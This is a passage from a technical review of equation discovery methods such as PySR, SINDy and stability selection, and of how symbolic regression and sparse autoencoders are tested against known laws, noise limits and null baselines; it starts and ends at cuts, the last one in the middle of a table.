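where φ and ψ are two of the state variables and k is a constant. In the data, ψ was on average eight times as large as k. The fraction ψ/(ψ + k) was therefore close to 8/9, and λ looked like a constant times φ. From noise-free data on the three state variables, PySR recovered only one of the three equations. Ioannou and colleagues name this masking as one of the main reasons. If someone used the approximation λ = 8.9φ for bacteria with ψ equal to k, where the fraction is 1/2, the rate would be 78% too high.

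When they gave PySR λ as a ready-made input, it recovered all three equations from clean data. With 5% noise it found only one. For the rate of change of ψ, the true equation was

ψ′ = 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ

and PySR returned 1.410 − λ. The number 1.410 is simply the average of λ in that simulation. The true constants have a meaning, since 3.78 is the quality of the new food and 2.079 is 0.55 times that. Someone who had the true equation could adapt it to another food, whereas 1.410 gives no clue about what to change.

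A new starting point doesn't always lead to new states, as with the oscillator restarted on the same circle. Ioannou and colleagues also trained a neural network on a pole swinging on a cart, using a limited range of starting angles and speeds. The network predicted some motions that started outside that range about as well as those that started inside it, mostly when they followed the same paths as the training data.

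Symbolic regression researchers increasingly test their formulas on unfamiliar data. *ERBench* (2026), an equation discovery benchmark, argues for judging programs by their accuracy outside the training range. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) tests formulas separately inside and outside that range, because a flexible formula can have a low error inside it without having the right form. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) uses PySR to imitate a neural network that analyses quantum spin systems. In one task, every formula listed had a negative explained variance on one group of unfamiliar inputs, so guessing the average would have been more accurate.

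However, extrapolation tests can miss errors too. *ERBench* warns that data from outside the range may not be enough to tell the candidates apart. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), which tests formulas on ranges extended to twice their original bounds, happens to contain an example. For one benchmark, a program called SeTGAP returned a formula very close to

2 − 1/(x⁴ + 1) − 1/(y⁴ + 1)

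and another program, TaylorGP, returned the number 2. At x = y = 1 they disagree completely, since the first formula gives 1. At x = y = 5 it gives 1.997, so a test on large inputs alone would barely distinguish it from a constant. PySR's formula for the same problem, built from quite different functions, also approaches 2.

### Hidden variables

Some equations fail because they lack a variable that nobody measured. Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics*, tested SINDy on data from two water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and a sensor measures only the lower level. Except when a tank overflows, the levels approximately follow

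x₁′ = −k₁√x₁ + k₂u
x₂′ = k₃√x₁ − k₄√x₂

where x₁ is the upper level, x₂ the lower level, u the pump voltage and the k's are constants.

SINDy had to predict x₂′ from x₂ and u, which no formula can do correctly. If k₃, k₄ and the lower level are all 1, the lower level rises at a rate of 1 when the upper level is 4 and falls at a rate of 0.5 when the upper level is 0.25. The lower level and the pump voltage can be the same in both cases, so a formula that contains only these two variables must give the same rate for both. A larger library or more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

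The equation that SINDy returned was nevertheless short:

x₂′ = −4.822x₂ + 0.740x₂u + 1.742u²

When Raffa Ugolini and colleagues ran the sparse model on test data, it explained 73% of the variance in the level in the lower tank. Adding square roots to the library, as the physics suggests, reduced this to 53%. They then assumed the form of the equation for the upper tank, guessed its constants and starting level, simulated it and gave the result to SINDy as an extra variable. Repeating this for many guesses and keeping the best one raised the explained variance to 93%. This improvement depended on knowing that there was an upper tank and roughly how it drains.

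A hidden variable is easier to deal with when one can calculate it from the measurements. For a machine that places electronic parts on circuit boards, the hidden variable was the speed of the moving head, and calculating it from the recorded positions raised the fit from 76% to 94%. The same method failed for the tanks, with a fit of 0%.

Turbulence closures may also have a hidden variable. Ugliotti and colleagues point out that a coarse grid loses information, so there is no reason to expect the stress to depend only on the velocities that remain. Their final model adds a field that describes the unresolved eddies.

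A wrong equation can have a lower error than the right one even in test runs of the whole equation. Raffa Ugolini and colleagues also studied a simulated oscillator with hysteresis, in which the restoring force depends on past movements through a hidden variable. SINDy found the right terms for the hidden variable when they supplied the true mass, stiffness and damping. When they searched for these values by trial instead, SINDy added a false term, and the damping coefficient came out as 0.21 instead of 5. This false model still had a lower error than the true structure on two of the three test runs, by 27% and 43%. The true structure did better only on the third, in which a slow push traces out the hysteresis directly.

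## How does equation discovery test whether a term belongs?

Raffa Ugolini and colleagues could tell that their better-fitting model was false because they had simulated the oscillator and knew its law. Someone who has only measurements needs another way to decide whether to keep a term. One simple way is to repeat the search on slightly different data and see whether the term comes back.

### Refitting on resampled data

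*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this idea into a procedure that works with almost any method of choosing variables. The user runs the method on a random half of the data, notes which variables it chose, and repeats this about 100 times with a new random half each time. The user then keeps the variables chosen in more than a set share of the runs, such as 90%.

"Stability Selection" tests its method on 115 samples of a bacterium, with data on the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacteria made vitamin B2. The values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could have no real connection to the vitamin. The lasso, a sparse regression with the same kind of penalty as a standard SAE, selected 14 shuffled genes when the penalty was set by accuracy on held-out data. When the test instead counted how often each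 gene was selected over many subsamples, four of the six intact genes stood clearly above the shuffled ones. All six did when the penalty on each gene was also varied at random.

The procedure comes with a bound on errors. If the method chooses q variables on average from p candidates, and π is the share of runs that a variable must reach, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

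With q = 10, p = 100 and π = 0.9, this is 100/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25, which can be derived step by step. If the method does at least as well as random guessing and treats all the false variables alike, the chance that it picks a given false variable from one half of the data is at most 10/100. If the data points are also independent, the chance that it picks that variable from both halves is at most 0.1², or 0.01. But a variable chosen in 90% of all halves must be chosen in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. Since a false variable is chosen in both halves with an average frequency of at most 0.01, the probability that this frequency reaches 0.8 is at most 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125. Over 100 candidates, these probabilities add up to at most 1.25.

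The bound is less useful for SINDy. With a library of 21 terms instead of 100, the same q and π give a bound of about six false terms. The assumptions also fail. Neighbouring moments of a recording are not independent, and some false terms resemble true ones much more than others do, as u³ resembles u in the Van der Pol oscillator. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that treating all false variables alike is a stronger assumption than they would like, although the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

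Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the procedure to use both halves of every split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), their bounds don't require the method to treat all false variables equally or to do better than guessing. However, the bounds limit the number of selected variables that had a low chance of selection, rather than the number of false ones, so a false term that the method picks nearly every time doesn't count as an error.

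*Ensemble-SINDy* applies resampling to differential equations. It draws rows from the data with replacement until it has as many as the original, so each draw contains about 63% of the original rows, some more than once. In tests on the Lorenz system, it fitted SINDy to 100 such draws, averaged the coefficients and deleted every term that appeared in fewer than 60% of the fits. A variant also draws random subsets of the library to discard unpromising terms first. This variant recovered the Lotka–Volterra equations from 21 yearly values in the hare and lynx records, while plain SINDy had missed them with 91.

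The improvement was largest for a reaction–diffusion equation with 20% noise. A noise-resistant version of SINDy never found the equation and returned a linear oscillator instead, but with resampling it found the right terms in 99.5% of runs. The 60% threshold has no error bound, though. A researcher can also learn the law from less data by starting the next experiment where the 100 models disagree most.

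Resampling can detect terms that depend on a few lucky data points, but not an error that all the data share. On the unit circle, every resample satisfies y = x²y + y³, so SINDy with a threshold of 0.5 would return the false x′ = y each time, with an inclusion probability of 1. The θ⁴ that replaced the pendulum's missing cosine would be just as stable. Resampling can also delete a true term. If two candidates are nearly interchangeable and each is chosen in about half of the fits, both fall below the 60% cutoff. To remedy this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one member of a related group is chosen.

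### Description length

Researchers usually choose a formula's length by finding the elbow in a curve, which leaves room for judgement. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, replace the elbow with one number per formula, its description length:

L = (N/2)[ln(2π × MSE) + 1] + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p

N is the number of data points, MSE the mean squared error after fitting, k the number of fitted constants and p the probability we give the formula before seeing the data. (π now has its usual value, about 3.14.) L is roughly the length of the shortest message that conveys both the formula and the data, in units called nats. The probability that a formula is true is proportional to e^(−L), so the formula that gives the shortest message is also the most probable.

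Suppose 100 data points lie near a straight line. A fitted line has a mean squared error of 1.00, and a fitted parabola has an error of 0.97. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base their prior on how often each operation appears in a collection of real formulas. For simplicity, this example assumes that every operation adds 2 nats to the negative log prior.

| | a + bx | a + bx + cx² |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 141.9 | 140.4 |
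| Constants | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Operations | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Description length | 152.8 | 159.6 |

The parabola fits better by 1.5 nats, but its penalty is 8.3 nats larger, so the line is nearly 900 times as plausible. With 1,000 points and the same two errors, the parabola would fit better by 15.2 nats and its penalty would be only 9.5 nats larger, making it about 320 times as plausible as the line. A small improvement in fit therefore counts for more when it persists over more data.

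The damped oscillator is a good test because its damping hardly showed at the elbow. When the errors in the estimated rates were 5% as large as the rates, leaving out the damping term doubled the mean squared error. Over 2,500 points, leaving it out adds a penalty of (2,500/2) × ln 2, or 866 nats, while including it adds a penalty of fewer than ten. The term clearly belongs, as long as the errors at different moments are independent.

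Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also compared a program that minimises description length with PySR on its default settings. When the data came from the line −2.3 + 4.1x, PySR found the line at low noise but returned overfitted formulas at high noise. They then generated data from the constant 31 plus noise, with three sample sizes and four noise levels. PySR returned an overcomplicated formula in every case, while their program always returned a constant. PySR's default rule scores each formula by how much it reduces the error of the next shorter one, and a constant has no shorter formula to improve on. The rule therefore always selects a formula that relates the two quantities, even when they are unrelated. This is a reason not to trust the default, though PySR's users can choose another rule.

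Description length detects terms that lengthen the formula by more than they shorten the description of the remaining error. But it compares only the formulas that the search has visited, and it depends on assuming the right kind of noise. If two laws fit equally well, it selects the shorter one, which on the unit circle is again x′ = y.

### The noise limit

With enough noise, even the true formula no longer pays for itself. Its most basic rival is a constant. The constant leaves two things unexplained, the noise, with variance s², and the variation of the true function over the measured range, with variance δ². The true formula leaves only the noise. Setting the two description lengths side by side, the true formula wins if

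(N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²) > Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

where Δ is the extra cost of its operations. For a formula with three constants, Δ = 10 and δ = 1, the limit with 100 data points is a noise level s of about 1.7. With 400 points it rises to about 3.5.

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, derived this limit and tested it on known formulas. At each noise level they generated 40 datasets and checked whether any formula had a shorter description than the true one. The share of datasets from which the true formula could be learned dropped abruptly near the predicted noise level. They conclude that beyond this point no method can identify the true law from the data alone. A program might still return it by luck, but the data would give no reason to prefer it. The true limit can be somewhat lower than the calculated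 one, because another wrong formula may reach a shorter description than the true one before the constant does.

More data and outside knowledge that makes the true formula more plausible from the start both raise the noise limit. Good predictions don't show that the noise is below this limit. Far above it, a constant predicts about as well as the true law, since nearly all of the error is noise. Predictions were worst, relative to the noise, close to the limit. There, many quite different formulas have similar description lengths, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this seems to be the norm for real datasets. They recommend averaging the predictions of many formulas, weighted by plausibility. To test whether a term belongs, one can add up the plausibility of all the formulas that contain it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention a rule of this kind, which keeps a variable if the total reaches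 one half.

### Accurate fits with the wrong formula

Researchers measure how often a program returns the right law by running it on data from laws they already know. Many of the standard test problems can't be used this way because they have no known formula. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that only 130 of the 252 problems in SRBench, a widely used collection, have one.

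In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 120 physics problems, most of them from Feynman's lectures, with realistic values for the variables. They called a fit accurate if its explained variance on test data was above 0.999, and separately checked whether the formula matched the true one, allowing for an added or multiplied constant. They then repeated the tests with one to three columns of random numbers added to each problem, much as O'Brien did with the hares and lynx. The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of problems out of 120. DSR, uDSR and E2E are programs that train neural networks to write formulas.

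| Program | Accurate fit | Right formula | Accurate fit, random columns added | Right formula, random columns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 70 | 24 | 37 | 6 |
| PySR | 57 | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| DSR | 51 | 19 | 52 | 4 |
| E2E | 22 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

uDSR accurately fitted all of the 30 easiest problems but found the right formula for 15. The random columns didn't lower DSR's accuracy, but about 45% of its accurate formulas used at least one of them. None of PySR's accurate formulas used a random column, although PySR found far fewer accurate formulas than it did without them.

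Matsubara and colleagues also asked 23 scientists, engineers and doctoral students to rate how close various formulas were to the true ones. The ratings had practically no correlation with explained variance (0.005). They correlated more strongly with edit distance (−0.42), and formulas at smaller distances tended to get higher ratings. Edit distance here is the number of nodes one must insert, delete or rename to turn one expression tree into the other, divided by the size of the true tree.

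Some of the formulas marked wrong may be right. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, reran the Matsubara problems with a list of acceptable forms for each formula. The success rate of SymbolicRegression.jl, the search engine inside PySR, rose from 26.7% to 44.7%, and another program, TiSR, reached 69.4%. However, these tests also stopped each search as soon as an acceptable formula appeared. A scientist looking for an unknown law can't do that, and still has to pick the right formula from the many the search produces.

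*ERBench* uses 1,000 secret formulas so that nobody can tune a program to them. On default settings, PySR recovered 29% of them, gplearn 5%, and DSR, E2E and Operon practically none. PySR recovered nearly all the Feynman formulas with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13. A newer program, *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), had the highest rate of exact recovery on every dataset in its comparison, though not always the highest accuracy. Noise makes accuracy an even poorer guide to whether a formula is correct. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports cases where the true formula fits imperfectly and a longer, wrong one fits better.

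SINDy has the same problem with differential equations. In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it on 70 chaotic systems, using a library that contained every term needed. They warn that the coefficients can be wrong even when the error in the predicted rates of change is extremely small. A model with many small false terms can follow the motion closely as long as the system stays near the states it normally visits. In theory, chaos can ensure that only one law fits the data exactly, as with the Lorenz system, but other equations still fit almost as well.

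These benchmarks test the program rather than the formula it returned. The 29% is an average over one set of artificial formulas, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do on a particular new system, which has its own noise and perhaps an unmeasured variable. A more informative test is to simulate data from a plausible law, with the same noise and sampling as the real data, and check whether the program recovers the law. Donovan and Su did nearly this for the fur records and found that SINDy's failure was to be expected.

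### One formula for several datasets

Testing a formula on data from several experiments can show that it fits only one of them. Multi-view symbolic regression looks for one formula that fits all the datasets, though its constants may differ between them. For each candidate formula, the program fits the constants to every dataset separately and combines the errors into a single score. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, de França and colleagues, 2025) compares four programs that can do this. Two add up the errors. The other two use only the largest error, so a formula can't make up for failing on one dataset by doing well on the rest.

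For example, the formula p = √(θd³), where p is a planet's orbital period and d is its distance from its star, fits the planets of several stars if θ can differ between stars. θ is 0.1319 for the Sun and would be twice that for a star of half the mass. Plotting θ against the mass of the star would then show that mass is the variable missing from the formula.

Russeil and colleagues used real measurements, including the light from six supernovae, the rotation of 26 groups of galaxies and a 1913 enzyme experiment with about six points per dataset. All four programs often found accurate formulas with few constants. Nobody knows the true formulas for these data, so the comparison can't show how many were right. For the flow of liquid through rough pipes, the researchers treated each pipe as a separate dataset but note that roughness should be a variable in the equation.

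The choice of which constants may vary between datasets is crucial. A multi-view search on several solitons would return the false one-way wave equation unless its coefficient had to be the same for every soliton. PySR and φ-SO allow both shared and varying constants, but the user has to decide which to use. Requiring the same terms in every equation doesn't guarantee correct constants. When all the falling balls had to have the same terms, the blue basketball's equation still had its drag backwards.

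### Units, symmetry and conservation

Physical knowledge can rule out candidate formulas before any fitting. φ-SO builds formulas one symbol at a time and uses the units of the variables to avoid steps that make no physical sense, such as adding a length to a speed. Russeil and colleagues describe it as highly efficient at recovering exact formulas when all the units are known. They couldn't use this feature in their tests because they didn't know the units of the constants.

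Almost any term can pass a units check if the units of its constant are unknown. In the basketball equation, x″ = −6.71 + 0.15v, the units match as long as 0.15 is a rate per second. The equation passes even though its drag term has the wrong sign.

In SINDy, the user can fix parts of the law in advance. Li and colleagues do this for a simulated quadcopter. They fix the terms and coefficients of the equations of rigid-body motion, which are well known, and use regression to find only the forces and torques. *ERBench* describes a more general approach, AI-Hilbert, which minimises the error on the data together with the distance from a set of background laws. When a formula follows from those laws, AI-Hilbert also gives a proof that a computer can check.

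Symmetries and conservation laws can also become equations for the coefficients. Take an oscillator with the linear law

x′ = ax + by
y′ = cx + dy

A linear law in the plane has the form x′ = ax + by and y′ = cx + dy. If the law must look the same after any rotation of the plane, then d = a and c = −b. This leaves two unknowns instead of four, and both equations then help to estimate the damping a. If x² + y² must stay constant, then xx′ + yy′ = ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² must be zero for all x and y, so a = d = 0 and c = −b.

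Such constraints rule out laws that violate them but can't distinguish between laws that satisfy them. The laws x′ = y and x′ = y(x² + y²), each with its matching equation for y′, both have the rotational symmetry and conserve x² + y², so data from the unit circle still fit both equally well. A false constraint is worse because it can remove a term that belongs. Assuming that the damped oscillator conserves x² + y², for example, would force the regression to delete the damping, and the resulting model would still explain 99.75% of the variance in the rates.

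## What happens when symbolic regression is applied to a neural network?

Researchers can also run symbolic regression on a trained neural network. They feed the network many inputs, record its outputs and search for a short formula that reproduces them, a procedure known as symbolic distillation. They can generate as much data as they like, without measurement noise. But the formula describes the network, which may not have learned the law behind its training data.

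### Fitting a formula to part of a network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulated particles that act on each other through springs, electric charges or gravity-like forces. One part of a graph network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles separately. The network adds up the messages that a particle receives, and another part turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Forces play a similar role in Newtonian mechanics, where a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the networks were trained only to predict accelerations, so the messages did not have to be forces.

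Cranmer and colleagues compared several versions of the network. In one, each message had 100 numbers. In another, each message had two or three, matching the number of dimensions in the simulated space. In a third, each message had 100 numbers with a penalty on their size, like the sparsity penalty of an SAE. They then ran symbolic regression on the message component that varied most.

| | 100 numbers | Two or three numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
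|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (springs, 2D) | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Variance in messages explained by true forces (springs, 2D) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Force laws recovered, out of 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The unrestricted network predicted the springs almost as well as the others, but its messages had almost nothing to do with forces. For a force that falls off as 1/r in three dimensions, symbolic regression on its messages returned

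(0.041 + cm₂)/r

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, and c is 0.021 if that particle is higher up and 0.067 if it isn't. The simulated force had no such switch.

A network can predict correctly with messages like these. Suppose, for example, that the true force is F, and each message holds the two numbers F + q and q, where q can be anything. The network adds up the messages and subtracts the second total from the first. The q's cancel, so the net force is right, but a formula fitted to the first number describes F + q.

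A shorter message leaves no room for q. Write e₁ and e₂ for two messages, f₁ and f₂ for the true forces, and φ for the part of the network that reads the sum. Ignoring mass, a network that is right for any number of particles must satisfy

φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂
φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

so φ is linear. If the messages also have as many numbers as the forces, φ can be inverted, and the messages are the forces apart from a linear change such as a rotation or rescaling.

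The penalty usually had the same effect, but it failed on both simulations with electric charges, even though the network trained with it predicted those about as well as the other versions did. The penalty applied while the network was learning how to represent forces. By contrast, researchers usually train an SAE on a finished network, so the SAE's penalty can't change what the network does.

Splitting the problem into parts also makes the search much smaller. If two unknown functions each require a search through a billion formulas, searching for both at once means a billion times a billion combinations. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on data from six bodies, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly.

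They also applied the method to a problem whose correct formula was unknown, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The formula they found had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the clumps, they got a formula of the same form. Its error on the excluded clumps was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network. This is good evidence that the formula extrapolates, but weaker evidence of a new mechanism. Its fitted exponent on distance is about 20, so neighbours count almost equally up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it, much as in the hand-designed formula.

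In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). They built more physics into their network, requiring it to compute one force for each pair of bodies, apply that force to the two bodies in opposite directions (Newton's third law), and divide the total force on each body by a learned number that served as its mass (Newton's second law). They also rotated the data randomly to discourage the network from treating any direction as special. They did not build in how the force depends on distance and mass, and PySR's best-scoring formula for the force was Newton's law of gravitation.

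The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. Refitting the masses using the formula reduced their average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies with little influence on others, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own path. Lemos and colleagues write that they could recover the law only because of what they had built in.

### Five formulas from one transformer

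A transformer has no component designed to represent forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, it explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

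Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had moved from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. Their main test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines everything else about it. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the network on each. If the network generalises from the state, the copies should give similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Often they didn't, and they also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

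They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each and two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. From its predictions on the test systems they drew five random samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. They ran PySR on each sample, with the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r as variables. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². PySR returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were

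F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

In the longer formula, the part outside the square brackets, 1/(1/r + m₂), rises from 0.5 to 0.91 as r goes from 1 to 10 for a star of mass 1. Newton's force falls by a factor of 100 over the same range. The shorter formula is nearly constant. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19m₁ is almost zero when masses are in solar units. Its cosine is then almost 1, and the cosine of that is always about 0.5403.

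Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which makes the same prediction for an orbit whichever sample it is in. A short formula in m₁, m₂ and r that fitted those predictions closely should have turned up more than once. The disagreement between the formulas suggests that no such formula fits well, and that PySR returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample. Their table of formulas doesn't include a measure of fit, which would have helped to settle this.

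### Why the oracle matters

The search itself could also cause a failure to find Newton's law. PySR missed most of the formulas in *ERBench*, and here it had 1,000 points and a short list of operations. To test this, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. For each test point, it finds the two most similar states in the training data and bases its prediction on their forces. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The variables, operations and number of points were therefore sufficient to find the law from good predictions.

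The control doesn't rule out noise as the cause of the meaningless formulas. The oracle's predictions are probably close to the true forces, whereas the transformer's contain larger errors. PySR might also return five meaningless formulas for a network that used Newton's law but made large errors. One could check this by adding errors as large as the transformer's to the oracle's predictions and rerunning PySR.

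The oracle was also given the planet's mass, which the force is proportional to. The transformer could learn the mass only from the two labelled moments in each test system, because a planet's path contains almost no information about it. Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. For the planets of our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. PySR then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

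### Is the law missing or out of reach?

The network may rely on many local rules rather than a single law, as Vafa and colleagues believe. It may represent something close to the law that fine-tuning fails to use or even destroys. Or it may predict orbits from other variables, in which case a formula in m₁, m₂ and r is the wrong thing to look for. Two replies from 2026 give some support to the last two explanations.

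*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the force. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout of the raw inputs reached 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing of those inputs. Symbolic regression on the network's readout gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of r and m₂. This is closer to Newton's law, but there the masses multiply 1/r².

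Fine-tuning had also made speed and distance harder to read from the network. Internò and colleagues blame its narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. Equal masses may not explain the five formulas, since Vafa and colleagues say they drew their stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict simulated supernovae poorly. Readouts of the gas's energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the task. Symbolic regression on one of the failed readouts still produced a tidy formula for the energy E in terms of the pressure P,

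E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2)

which has no physical basis. For a simulation that the network predicted better, the same method gave E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can be able to state a law and still not apply it. They gave three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's coordinates and a few force values, without mentioning that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the missing values badly, although any of them could have stated Newton's law if asked.

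A successful readout has the opposite weakness, because it can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show this in transformers trained on simulated orbits. When a network could use the last 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an explained variance of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only two positions, the readout recovered the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough in principle, since they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. The network with the longer history predicted better, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the one that fits ellipses.

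Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an explained variance of about 0.83. A network that works mainly with ellipses could produce that correlation, because the force on a planet depends on where it is in its orbit. Vafa and colleagues' transformer was also given long histories, which makes an ellipse-based method plausible. Its task was harder because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of its codes for the bins recovered position with an explained variance of only 0.86, although the network may store position in a more complicated way.

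Networks also learn unfamiliar variables in other settings. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on gravity represented the system with mixtures of the distance and its rate of change. A formula in the distance alone could not express such a variable. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so the networks had kept the information they needed to predict moves.

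For the orbits, researchers could add the ellipse's size and shape to PySR's variables and see whether the five samples then yield the same formula. This would test whether the original variables were wrong, but not whether the network uses the variables in the formula. To test that, they would have to change the relevant quantity inside the network, for example by increasing the activations that encode the force, and check whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply.

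## Can sparse autoencoders produce convincing features from nothing?

When O'Brien added columns of random numbers to the hare and lynx data, SINDy included them in its equations. SAEs can be tested in a similar way by removing what they are supposed to discover and measuring how far their scores fall. Researchers have done this by replacing parts of an SAE with random numbers, and by training SAEs on untrained language models. They have also tested whether SAEs find the known features in artificial data.

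### Most of the true features missing

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and used them as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these features, with random strengths. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and an L0 of 20. To measure recovery, the researchers compared each true feature with the closest dictionary direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two are identical, and anything above 0.8 is a good match.

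In one setting, where all the features were equally common, three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the other setting, the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest once in 316,000. This is closer to real SAEs, where a few features are active often and most are rarely active. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

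Explained variance can be this high because features that occur more often contribute more to it. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. Missing a rare feature therefore barely lowers explained variance, just as deleting the damping term from the oscillator's equations lost only 0.25% of the variance.

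This doesn't explain the setting with equal frequencies, where BatchTopK fitted two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions. The guarantee from mutual coherence doesn't apply there, because for codes with 20 active features it requires every overlap between directions to be below 1/39, or 0.026, and two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. TopK still succeeded, so the features could be found. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

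They also tried SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated and partly arranged in hierarchies. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest direction was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs. Explained variance was 0.90 for TopK and between 0.77 and 0.84 for the others, and the four designs ranked in the same order on both measures. So a higher explained variance at the same L0 can still indicate a better dictionary, even though no particular value shows that the dictionary is correct.

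### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with three null baselines. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen encoder, the directions along which the SAE measures its input are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary. In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

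Besides explained variance, the comparison used three common tests, including sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, the researchers pick the one or five features that best separate two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on them. In causal editing, they replace part of the code for "Paris" with the code for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

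The remaining test is the automatic interpretation score. A language model writes a short description of a feature from up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. A second model uses that description to predict which of 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, are the activating ones. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The last row gives the scores for always outputting the average activation, guessing the class, or making an edit that has no effect.

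| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
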